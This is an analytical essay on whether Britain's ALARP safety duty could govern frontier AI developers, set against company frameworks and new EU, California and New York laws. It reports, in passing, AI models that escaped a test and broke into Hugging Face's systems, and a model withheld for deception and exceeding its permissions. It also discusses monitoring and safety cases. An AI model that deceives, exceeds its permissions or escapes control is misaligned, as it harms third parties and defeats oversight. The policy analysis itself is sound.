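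In 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and Europe. In it, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks "exceed acceptable risk levels" unless further safeguards reduce them. It also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and from losing control of a model. But the tiers it uses to judge acceptability describe what a model can do, and none specifies a probability of harm.

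Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. When it revised its policy, Google DeepMind (2025) described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" as part of its process. This commits the company to deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but not to any particular level of risk. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. According to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it adds lower thresholds that trigger proportionate safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. The company also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of normal development. This is good practice by HSE's standards, though the company doesn't promise to keep looking for further precautions.

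Anthropic comes closest to HSE's idea of tolerating a risk for the sake of its benefits. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, analysing the risk left after safeguards and explaining whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify it. HSE allows that argument only below the ceiling, and only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable. Anthropic has no ceiling, and instead recommends that the whole industry keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but the policy itself doesn't require a number.

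One of Anthropic's smaller commitments resembles ALARP more closely than anything else in these policies does. If a competitor adopts a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so. This is roughly HSE's idea of good practice combined with a cost test. It is stricter in one respect, because HSE doesn't make a standard compulsory just because an ambitious company has adopted it. But the commitment depends on a competitor acting first, and Anthropic compares its cost with the competitor's cost, not with the harm avoided. Anthropic also says it won't necessarily delay a model to comply.

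### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's earlier promises were stricter. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, says the first version of the policy set out the safeguards each level of capability would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. It dropped this general commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

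Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total danger depends on every developer, so if one company paused while the others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused could also no longer do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

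Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must at least match their protection. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, which is the situation that motivated the rewrite.

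Anthropic clarified in April that it may still choose to pause at any time. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the Risk Report. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a supporter who had pushed for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had said in earlier versions that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. This is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means that the old pledge never bound the company as a statute would have.

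OpenAI has a clause for the same problem, which lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

A chemical company in Britain couldn't use this argument. HSE compares each precaution with the risk the company itself creates, so it would not accept the excuse that a competitor would make the same chlorine with worse valves. The British rule is easier to defend because an inspector can also visit the competitor. Anthropic has no such assurance about its competitors, and it recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of every relevant developer.

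### Twelve policies scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored all twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in older high-risk industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 per cent.

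| Area | Median company | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, ideally the maximum probability and severity of harm it will accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition an outsider could measure. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company with no stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it becomes laxer. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about serious steps like pausing development.

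The low totals partly reflect how the companies were scored. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the scheme they took their criteria from, and they accept that a young industry would naturally do badly against industries with decades of practice. They scored what the companies had written, so a careful company with a vague policy would score lower than it deserved. Several policies have changed since, including Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's, but the finding on risk tolerance still fits what Anthropic and OpenAI publish.

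The main difference between these policies and British law is that a developer whose model stays below a threshold, or whose safeguards pass its own review, has no general obligation to ask what more it could reasonably do. The absence of a number matters less, since the courts have enforced the 1974 Act for fifty years without one.

### Who decides whether a company has kept its word

In February 2026, critics claimed that OpenAI had broken its own policy. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and the critics argued that the policy required safeguards against misalignment (a model acting in ways its developer didn't intend) for a model with that rating. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability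 to work independently for long periods.

Both sides can cite the text of the policy. OpenAI's table of thresholds includes the condition "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" in the column describing the danger, but doesn't repeat it in the next column, which lists the safeguards.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly worked on their own for days, and Fortune noted that this would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's reading. An inspector or a court would settle a similar dispute about a British chemical plant.

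Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had responded by pausing some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI also began requiring closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Under the 1974 Act, it would have to explain why a precaution that was practicable in August had not been practicable in June. The judge in *Walsh* raised a similar point about an employer that started raising its tail lifts after an accident.

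The same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. The 2025 policy requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. It was still rewriting the policy in August and seems not to have published a replacement by late November.

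OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes some of the new practice, including safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Voluntary policies can therefore restrain a company, at some cost to it, but much of the restraint here came after an accident, and OpenAI alone decided how much was enough.

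### What the new AI laws require

According to GovAI, company policies like these served as a foundation for new rules in the European Union, California and New York. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way.

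Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a developer to "describe and justify" how it decides whether the risks from a model are acceptable. The developer normally has to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with the model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. METR's (2025) template for policies of this kind has a section headed "Risk acceptance determination".

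This requires more than disclosure, because a developer that finds the risk unacceptable must stop or add safeguards. But the developer chooses the criteria, and the Code doesn't impose a general duty to keep reducing a risk that meets them. It is as if HSE had asked each chemical company to propose its own upper limit and required little in the tolerable band below it. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge a weak justification, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Office uses those powers often, its view of what counts as acceptable could become a common standard.

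California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set capability thresholds and apply safeguards. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company can also lawfully change its framework, including by weakening its commitments, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

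California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's criterion for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths but, unlike SB 53, it sets a maximum frequency.

New York's RAISE Act, in the form that takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. Large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

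| Rule | What the company must do | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 Act (Great Britain) | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | The courts, in the end | Level of safety |
| EU Code of Practice | Set criteria for acceptable risk, and go ahead only if the model meets them | The developer, subject to challenge by the AI Office | Process, with a condition for going ahead |
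| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework and comply with it | The developer | Disclosure, and keeping its own promises |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Publish a framework, comply with it and report incidents | The developer | Disclosure, and keeping its own promises |

### Whether the 1974 Act already applies

HSE says that the 1974 Act covers risks from AI used at work. The duty to control those risks falls first on the employer using the AI. If a warehouse company uses a model to steer its forklift trucks, the company must reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 6 of the Act also puts duties on those who design or supply "any article for use at work", but the Act defines such articles as plant and components of plant. It is doubtful whether a model that a customer uses over the internet is either.

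Section 3, which protects people outside the business, could reach much further. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen and people died, prosecutors would have to argue that the developer had run its business in a way that exposed the public to a risk. No British court appears to have considered whether section 3 covers a developer whose model somebody else misuses, and no published legal opinion seems to settle the question.

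Some older cases would help the prosecution. In *R v Mara* (1987), a cleaning company left a machine at a shop and agreed to let the shop's staff use it. A damaged cable electrocuted one of them. The Court of Appeal upheld a director's conviction, even though the cleaners weren't working at the time, because leaving the machine for others to use was part of how the company ran its business. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords held that a chemical company's business included repairs done by an outside contractor. Section 3 also applies outside industry. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

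The defence would say that a deliberate crime by a stranger is different from a faulty cable. If section 3 covered every foreseeable misuse of a product, it would seem to make criminals of the companies that sell kitchen knives and vans. A prosecutor could reply that a knife maker has no control over a knife after selling it, whereas a developer runs its chatbot on computers it controls and can monitor or end a conversation. This reply is weaker for a model that anyone can download and run on their own machine. The case against a developer would be strongest if its own model escaped during training and endangered people, because no outside criminal would be involved.

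Even on the widest reading, the Act would leave large gaps. It protects health and safety, so it wouldn't cover an attack that cost billions but put nobody in physical danger. It applies to work in Great Britain, which probably includes the models that Google DeepMind develops in London but not a model that a company trains and runs entirely in California. HSE would also have to decide that prosecuting an AI developer was a sensible use of its inspectors, who have no record of assessing frontier models. If a case did reach court, the reversed burden of proof in section 40 would help the prosecution.

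Parliament could settle the question. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, but it does not seem to have introduced a bill by autumn 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the companies, but it can't order a developer to add a safeguard or withhold a model.

### Proposals for a duty of care

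American legislators have come closer to imposing a general duty. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state dropped the ban when it rewrote the Act to resemble California's later law, SB 53.

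Supporters of such a duty can argue that it adds little to existing law, since people harmed by a company's negligence can already sue. The main change is that a public authority could act earlier, whereas a claimant usually has to wait for the harm and then prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. Causation would be hard to prove if a criminal had used several models along with ordinary textbooks. Opponents reply that "unreasonable" is too vague for a technology without established standards, so a company couldn't know in advance whether it was complying. British employers faced the same vagueness in 1974, although they had decades of case law and many industrial standards to consult.

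A duty of reasonable care would still be less strict than ALARP. Under the ordinary American negligence test, a company can usually leave out a precaution that costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent, which amounts to a disproportion factor of 1. The injured person or the state would normally have to prove that the company had fallen short, whereas section 40 puts the burden of proof on the company.

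## What would a frontier AI developer have to show under an ALARP duty?

Suppose a British court held that section 3 covers AI developers, or Parliament passed an equivalent duty. A company then wants to release a new model through a chat service, but its own tests suggest the model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. The company would have to assess the release much as HSE expected a chemical site to assess its chlorine tank. The company and its figures are invented.

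### Who is at risk, and from what

The developer is the dutyholder because it creates the risk and decides which safeguards the model has. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave the main responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. A firm that builds a laboratory assistant on top of the model would have its own duty, but it couldn't retrain the model or see what other customers ask it.

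Individual risk is a nearly useless measure for a contagious disease because roughly everyone is exposed, whereas an analyst can map the area at risk around a chlorine tank. Suppose the model created a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an outbreak that killed a million people. Spread over 8 billion people, this would add about 1 in 80 million to each person's yearly risk of death, far inside HSE's broadly acceptable band. The case for more safeguards would rest almost entirely on societal risk, and HSE has been reluctant to enforce on that basis alone.

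The company would then choose a representative set of scenarios. In one, a novice makes a known toxin and kills ten people. In another, someone with laboratory experience uses the model to complete a step they had failed at, and thousands die. In the worst, a well-funded group releases a disease that kills a million. The set would also need to include a scenario in which someone steals the model and removes its safeguards. The company could hardly argue that these events are not reasonably foreseeable, since developers publish policies that name biological weapons as a danger.

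### What more could the company do?

The company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, has a filter that checks questions and answers, and bans customers who keep making them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) sketch a similar chain of safeguards. In their example, the model learned about such weapons from training data that is too large to clean completely. The developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse, finds that this is imperfect, and adds a second kind of training that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. Somebody in the company then accepts whatever risk remains.

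An inspector applying HSE's two questions would also ask the company to list further measures and give a reason for leaving out each one.

| Further measure | How it reduces the risk | The company's likely reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Longer testing | Finds ways round the safeguards before criminals do | The release would be two months late |
| Stronger filters | Catch more disguised requests | They cost £50 million a year and block some honest students |
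| Restricted access | Only customers whose identity and work the company has checked can ask about dangerous biology | Checks are expensive and drive customers away |
| Delay | Gives governments and laboratories time to improve their defences | A competitor would release first |
| No release | Removes the risk from customers, though not from theft | The company would lose all the income, and users all the benefits |

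The list could be longer. In their sketch, Feakins and colleagues move on from the training data once it is clear that nobody can clean it completely, but an inspector would ask how much of the dangerous material the company could remove and how much that would cost.

HSE told its inspectors to expect every reasonably practicable option or combination of options, so a developer couldn't offer restricted access as a substitute for stronger filters if both were reasonably practicable. It could argue that the filters would reduce risk by less once it had checked its customers. The duty might not extend to forbidding a release, since HSE says it can't stop a business by rejecting a design that the business can't do without.

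### The sum

The stronger filters cost £50 million a year. With a VPF of £2 million and a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £20 million for each death it can expect to avoid. The filters are therefore compulsory if they avoid more than 2.5 deaths a year on average. That means cutting the yearly chance of an event that would kill a million people by more than 2.5 in a million, or of one that would kill 10,000 people by more than 2.5 in 10,000.

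The company has to add up the deaths avoided across the scenarios. If the filters cut the chance of the larger event by 2 in a million and of the smaller one by 1 in 10,000, neither reduction is enough alone, but together they avoid three deaths a year on average.

These thresholds look low, but a safeguard may not pass them easily, because someone has to estimate how much it reduces the risk. Suppose the company asks two experts how likely the model, with its present safeguards, is to lead to a million deaths, and they disagree tenfold on each of three steps.

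| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the model supplies what the attacker lacked | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that the attack then kills a million people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly chance of the event | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths avoided a year if the filters halve that chance | 50 | 0.05 |
| Value of those deaths | £100 million | £100,000 |
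| Spending limit at a factor of 10 | £1 billion | £1 million |
| Filters at £50 million | Compulsory | The company may refuse |

Neither expert's estimates are absurd, but three tenfold disagreements put them a thousandfold apart. On the first expert's figures, the filters are worth buying even at a disproportion factor of 1, while on the second's, the company could refuse them even at a factor of 100. Whether British law says "grossly disproportionate" or "disproportionate" would therefore make no difference to this decision.

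Surveys are unlikely to show how much a particular safeguard would reduce risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, respondents put the probability of catastrophe above 5 per cent for all 24 kinds of AI risk, and above 10 per cent for five of them, even assuming that companies and governments had taken cost-effective measures. But the survey concerned AI in general and did not estimate what one company's filter would achieve.

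HSE applies the precautionary principle in cases like this. The filters would probably count as a measure that looks reasonable on its face, especially if other developers already use similar ones. The burden of proof also favours requiring them, because a company with only the second expert to rely on would have to persuade a court to believe him over the first. But the principle doesn't set a limit on the measures required. Not releasing the model would also reduce the risk, and on the first expert's figures that reduction would be worth a great deal.

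The VPF is a further weakness in the calculation, because nobody estimated it for losses on this scale. A million deaths at £2 million each comes to £2 trillion, about two-thirds of Britain's annual national income. The calculation still has meaning, because the VPF describes tiny changes in each person's own risk, and the change here is still tiny. But the calculation leaves out the effects of a million deaths on hospitals, the economy and the survivors. Including those effects would raise the spending limit by an unknown amount.

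The answer also depends on whose deaths count. If an outbreak killed a million people spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 of them would be British. Counting only those deaths would divide the filters' safety benefit by about 120, making them much harder to justify. No court seems to have faced this question, because the victims of British chemical plants have usually lived nearby.

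### What counts as sacrifice?

Asquith defined the sacrifice as "money, time or trouble". The £50 million is easy to assess, but the sacrifice in the other measures is mostly time and lost business, which HSE's rules for chemical plants and oil platforms cover only by analogy.

Under Asquith's test, a company can count the two-month delay against a precaution, but it must still compare the delay with the risk. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, months before its models attacked Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time. This account comes from employees whom the New York Times did not name. If it is right, the executives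 gave a reason for refusing a precaution without any of the weighing that British law requires. A court would want to know how long the monitoring would have taken to set up and what that delay would have cost.

The cost of a delay depends heavily on whether the company loses income or only postpones it. Suppose the new model would earn £1 billion a month more than the old one. If a month's delay loses that income for good, another month of testing is compulsory only if it avoids at least 50 deaths. If the income arrives a month late, as HSE assumes for oil left in the ground, the company loses about £3 million in interest at 3.5 per cent a year, and the testing is compulsory if it avoids at least about 0.15 deaths.

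Developers can fairly argue that a delayed model, unlike oil left in the ground, loses value because a better one will replace it within months. But customers can keep paying for the old model during the delay, and the company can use the idle computers for something else. HSE would expect the developer to subtract those gains from the cost of the delay. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and a tendency to exceed its permissions, it hoped to train later models from the same base, according to thezvi's commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. At least some of that investment was therefore postponed rather than lost. OpenAI now says that its safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", so it evidently regards some delay as practicable.

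Users' losses are harder to classify. A company can't count costs that fall on other people, so it can't count the loss to a student whose question the filter blocks. But HSE does count danger that a precaution shifts onto others, such as workers who change chemical drums, and a developer might argue that a filter that slows vaccine research shifts danger onto patients in the same way. If the model would save ten lives a year by speeding up research without the filter, but only seven with it, the filter could cause more deaths than it prevents.

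This argument probably fails under the existing rules, because the patients are no worse off than they were before the model existed, whereas the drum workers face a new danger. The company can also avoid most of the loss by checking who its researchers are and giving them fuller access. The argument is stronger as a reason for Parliament to write the duty differently. Fingleton's proposed test for nuclear power, which depends on whether a precaution would prevent "a desirable activity", would let a court consider the vaccines.

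The drawback of precautions that developers talk about most is losing ground to competitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for shared standards that would let companies take precautions without falling behind. OpenAI says that its own pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it had to choose without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

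This helps a developer very little, because HSE disregards a project's financial viability. HSE's note on shifted danger also requires the company to consider the added risk only "to the extent over which the duty holder exercises control", and no developer controls its competitors' safeguards.

A better version of the argument concerns the filter's benefit rather than its cost. A terrorist refused by one model can try another. If a rival's model gives the same help, the stronger filter may not reduce the chance of an attack at all, which would leave its value in the cost-benefit calculation close to zero. Chlorine plants are different, because making one safer protects the people living near it whatever happens at other plants.

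*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains why this reasoning is dangerous. Many developers already judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If each compares its new model with what is already available, total risk can keep rising even though each increase looks small, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" pattern. If five companies had similar models on the market, each could show that its own filter was pointless. A regulator could avoid this by asking what the filter would achieve if every developer under the duty had one. This test goes further than HSE's guidance, and it wouldn't help with models released by companies outside Britain's reach.

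### When a handful of companies write the rules

Most British employers avoid this arithmetic by following good practice, but an AI developer would find little good practice to follow. Feakins and colleagues contrast frontier AI with industries where companies can derive their safety requirements from regulations and standards, and say that deriving these requirements is one of the hardest parts of writing a safety case for advanced AI.

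The candidates are recent and include California's law, the EU's Code of Practice and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. OpenAI (2026) says its practices align with the first two. These documents mostly call for a company to have a process. None of them describes how good a filter for dangerous biological content has to be, whereas a standard for guarding saws describes the guard itself.

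Companies may soon write something more specific. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. HSE wouldn't object to companies writing the standard, but it would want to hear from people outside the industry and from smaller developers, who might have to bear the cost of rules written by three large companies. A British regulator that vetted the standard would need specialists who understand the filters as well as HSE's specialists understand valves.

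HSE does not generally require every company to match the best safeguard that any of them uses, but there are reasons to be stricter with frontier AI developers. There are few of them, their products are similar, and an attacker will look for the weakest filter, so the public gets much less from one developer having an excellent safeguard than from five having adequate ones.

The objection is that the best safeguard for one company may be a poor one for another. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm. That may work well with OpenAI's monitors but be impractical with a system that raises ten times as many false alarms. A strict rule would also affect which safeguards companies try. A rich developer could adopt expensive measures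 partly to burden its rivals, or developers could quietly agree that nobody should go first, for fear of the ratchet that Fingleton described in nuclear power.

HSE's withdrawn note suggests a compromise. When inspectors judged whether a cost was gross, they could look at what others had done in comparable circumstances, and they expected companies to adopt new technology unless the companies could show gross disproportion "unequivocally". On that approach, a company would have to list a rival's better filter among its further measures and explain why it had not adopted it. Incompatibility with its system might be a good explanation, but expense would be a weak one if a competitor was already paying for the filter.

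### Safety cases for AI

A company would set out this whole argument in a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, made the early proposal that much of the later work builds on. They divided a safety case into four parts:

- the objective, which defines "safe enough"
- the argument that the system meets it
- the evidence for the argument
- the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

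Reviewers should assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, which is close to the reversed burden of proof in section 40.

Buhl and colleagues' sample objective treats a risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million a year or more. The figure is an illustration, but it matches HSE's lower line for 1,000 deaths, below which risks are broadly acceptable. HSE's upper line is 100 times higher. The sample therefore has no tolerable band, and a developer that met it would already be in the region where British inspectors mostly don't ask for further risk reduction. Buhl and colleagues mention ALARP elsewhere, as the middle of three regions that other industries use, but they don't develop the idea.

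Buhl and colleagues expected the first safety cases to argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The imaginary company can't use that argument, because its tests show that its model is capable enough. It would have to show that its safeguards work, and in 2024 they thought nobody yet knew how to do this reliably for a model with significant dangerous capabilities. They concluded that a company should not release such a model until it could make an adequate safety case. By January 2025 no frontier developer had published a safety case, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

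Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law, think that much of this work uses the term "safety case" without the method behind it. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the start, with testing as only one step. AI safety cases tend to argue that a finished model is safe because nobody could find a problem with it. Feakins and colleagues fear "paper safety", in which a document only approves a decision already made, much as happened with the Nimrod. The criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who described a safety case as a document that developers start during design and keep updating after release.

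The two groups also disagree about turning safety practices into rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to identify the best practices, then require them for later models of similar capability. Feakins and colleagues dislike the idea of making safety cases into fixed rules, because a safety case is meant to fit its argument to the system. British practice does some of both, since an operator's safety case must show that the operator meets good practice and goes beyond it where necessary.

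Feakins and colleagues also make the clearest proposal to use ALARP for frontier AI. They point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would seem to be infinite, and no calculation could permit its release. They say ALARP eases this problem, because a developer might release the model once further reductions in risk would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing it, and the developer must take every precaution it can think of, including not releasing the model. The test works only if somebody puts a finite value on the loss. Their worked example of safeguards against weapons includes no costs, so it doesn't show how a developer would decide to stop adding safeguards.

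Other recent papers give ALARP a smaller or different role. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists it among the established ways of setting limits on risk, but notes that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models, including neural networks, that engineers want to use in safety-critical work. In that setting, the dutyholder is the engineer who relies on the model, not the company that built it. The paper also defines ALARP as companies reducing risk until further reduction is "disproportionate", rather than "grossly disproportionate".

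In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge as models improve, which makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation. 卜 reports in the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must reply to it. Each of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run. This internal process is more serious than the one that produced the Nimrod safety case. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment, so they wouldn't govern the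 imaginary company's release. Neither news account mentions ALARP or any comparison of costs with risks.

The reviewers with a veto are also OpenAI's own managers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had helped to lead its safety-case work. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whichever account is right, the people who write and challenge a company's safety case, unlike an HSE inspector, depend on that company for their jobs.

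In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the step but thought it fell short of Altman's promise of access equal to an employee's. One of the assessors, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use. To check the imaginary company's release, an outsider would also need to see its list of rejected measures, with the cost and estimated benefit of each.

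## Could the duty restrain developers if no ceiling is agreed?

An ALARP duty could force a frontier AI developer to add safeguards even if nobody had agreed on a ceiling for risk, but it would be much less effective at making the developer stop. In British safety regulation, the ceiling rules out activities that are too dangerous, while the cost test below it applies to one further safety measure at a time and sets no limit on total risk. Without a ceiling, a developer that had taken every measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduced would have met its duty and could go ahead, however much risk remained.

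Suppose two developers each start with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster. The first buys cheap safeguards and gets the chance down to 1 in a million. The second is building something nobody knows how to control, so it tries everything available and only gets the chance down to 1 in 1,100. Both have complied with the duty, although the second is about 900 times more dangerous. The duty therefore requires the smallest reduction in risk when people know little about controlling a technology. Feakins and colleagues, who favour using ALARP for AI, accept this outcome.

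The missing ceiling also weakens the cost test. HSE expects the disproportion factor to rise as a risk approaches the ceiling, so without a ceiling an inspector can't tell whether a developer's factor should be 2, 10 or more.

### Whether "don't release it" counts as a measure

The duty could stop a model if a court treated withholding it as one more precaution. HSE's view that it can't reject a design essential to the business weighs against this, and no court seems to have considered the question for AI. If a court did accept the argument, a VPF of £2 million and a factor of 10 would mean a company had to give up as much as £20 million of profit for each death it could expect to avoid. A model that made £20 billion a year in profit could stay on sale until its expected toll reached 1,000 deaths a year, equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people.

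This would be a kind of ceiling, but an unusual one. It is 100,000 times laxer than HSE's line for chemical sites would be if extended to a million deaths. It also rises with profit, so a model that earned ten times as much would be allowed ten times the risk, whereas HSE's ceiling does not depend on profit. The developer would also be estimating the probability that determines whether it can sell its own product.

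### What the duty could do without a ceiling

Judges applied the test in *Edwards* almost 40 years before HSE published any limits, so courts can enforce such a duty without a numerical limit. But those judges were dealing with mines and factories, where an accident might kill dozens or hundreds of people and a judge could ask what other mines did. Their record is good evidence that a court could decide whether a developer should have added a filter, but not that it could decide whether a whole technology was too dangerous, because judges applying this test were rarely asked to decide that.

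The duty also requires much less agreement than a ceiling would. Suppose a filter costs £10 million a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill a million people. If developers must spend up to £20 million to prevent each expected death, they must install the filter whenever the yearly chance of the attack is above 1 in a million. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in 10 and someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 would disagree strongly about whether the model should exist, but they would have to agree that the duty requires the filter.

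A fixed ceiling does not require a company already under it to reduce risk further. Under ALARP, once one developer has shown that a safeguard works at a bearable cost, the others will struggle to call that cost grossly disproportionate. Koessler and colleagues (2024) also note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the principle may keep companies working to reduce risk. Developers would also bear the burden of proof, so one that had never analysed a precaution would, like the Coal Board, struggle to justify omitting it.

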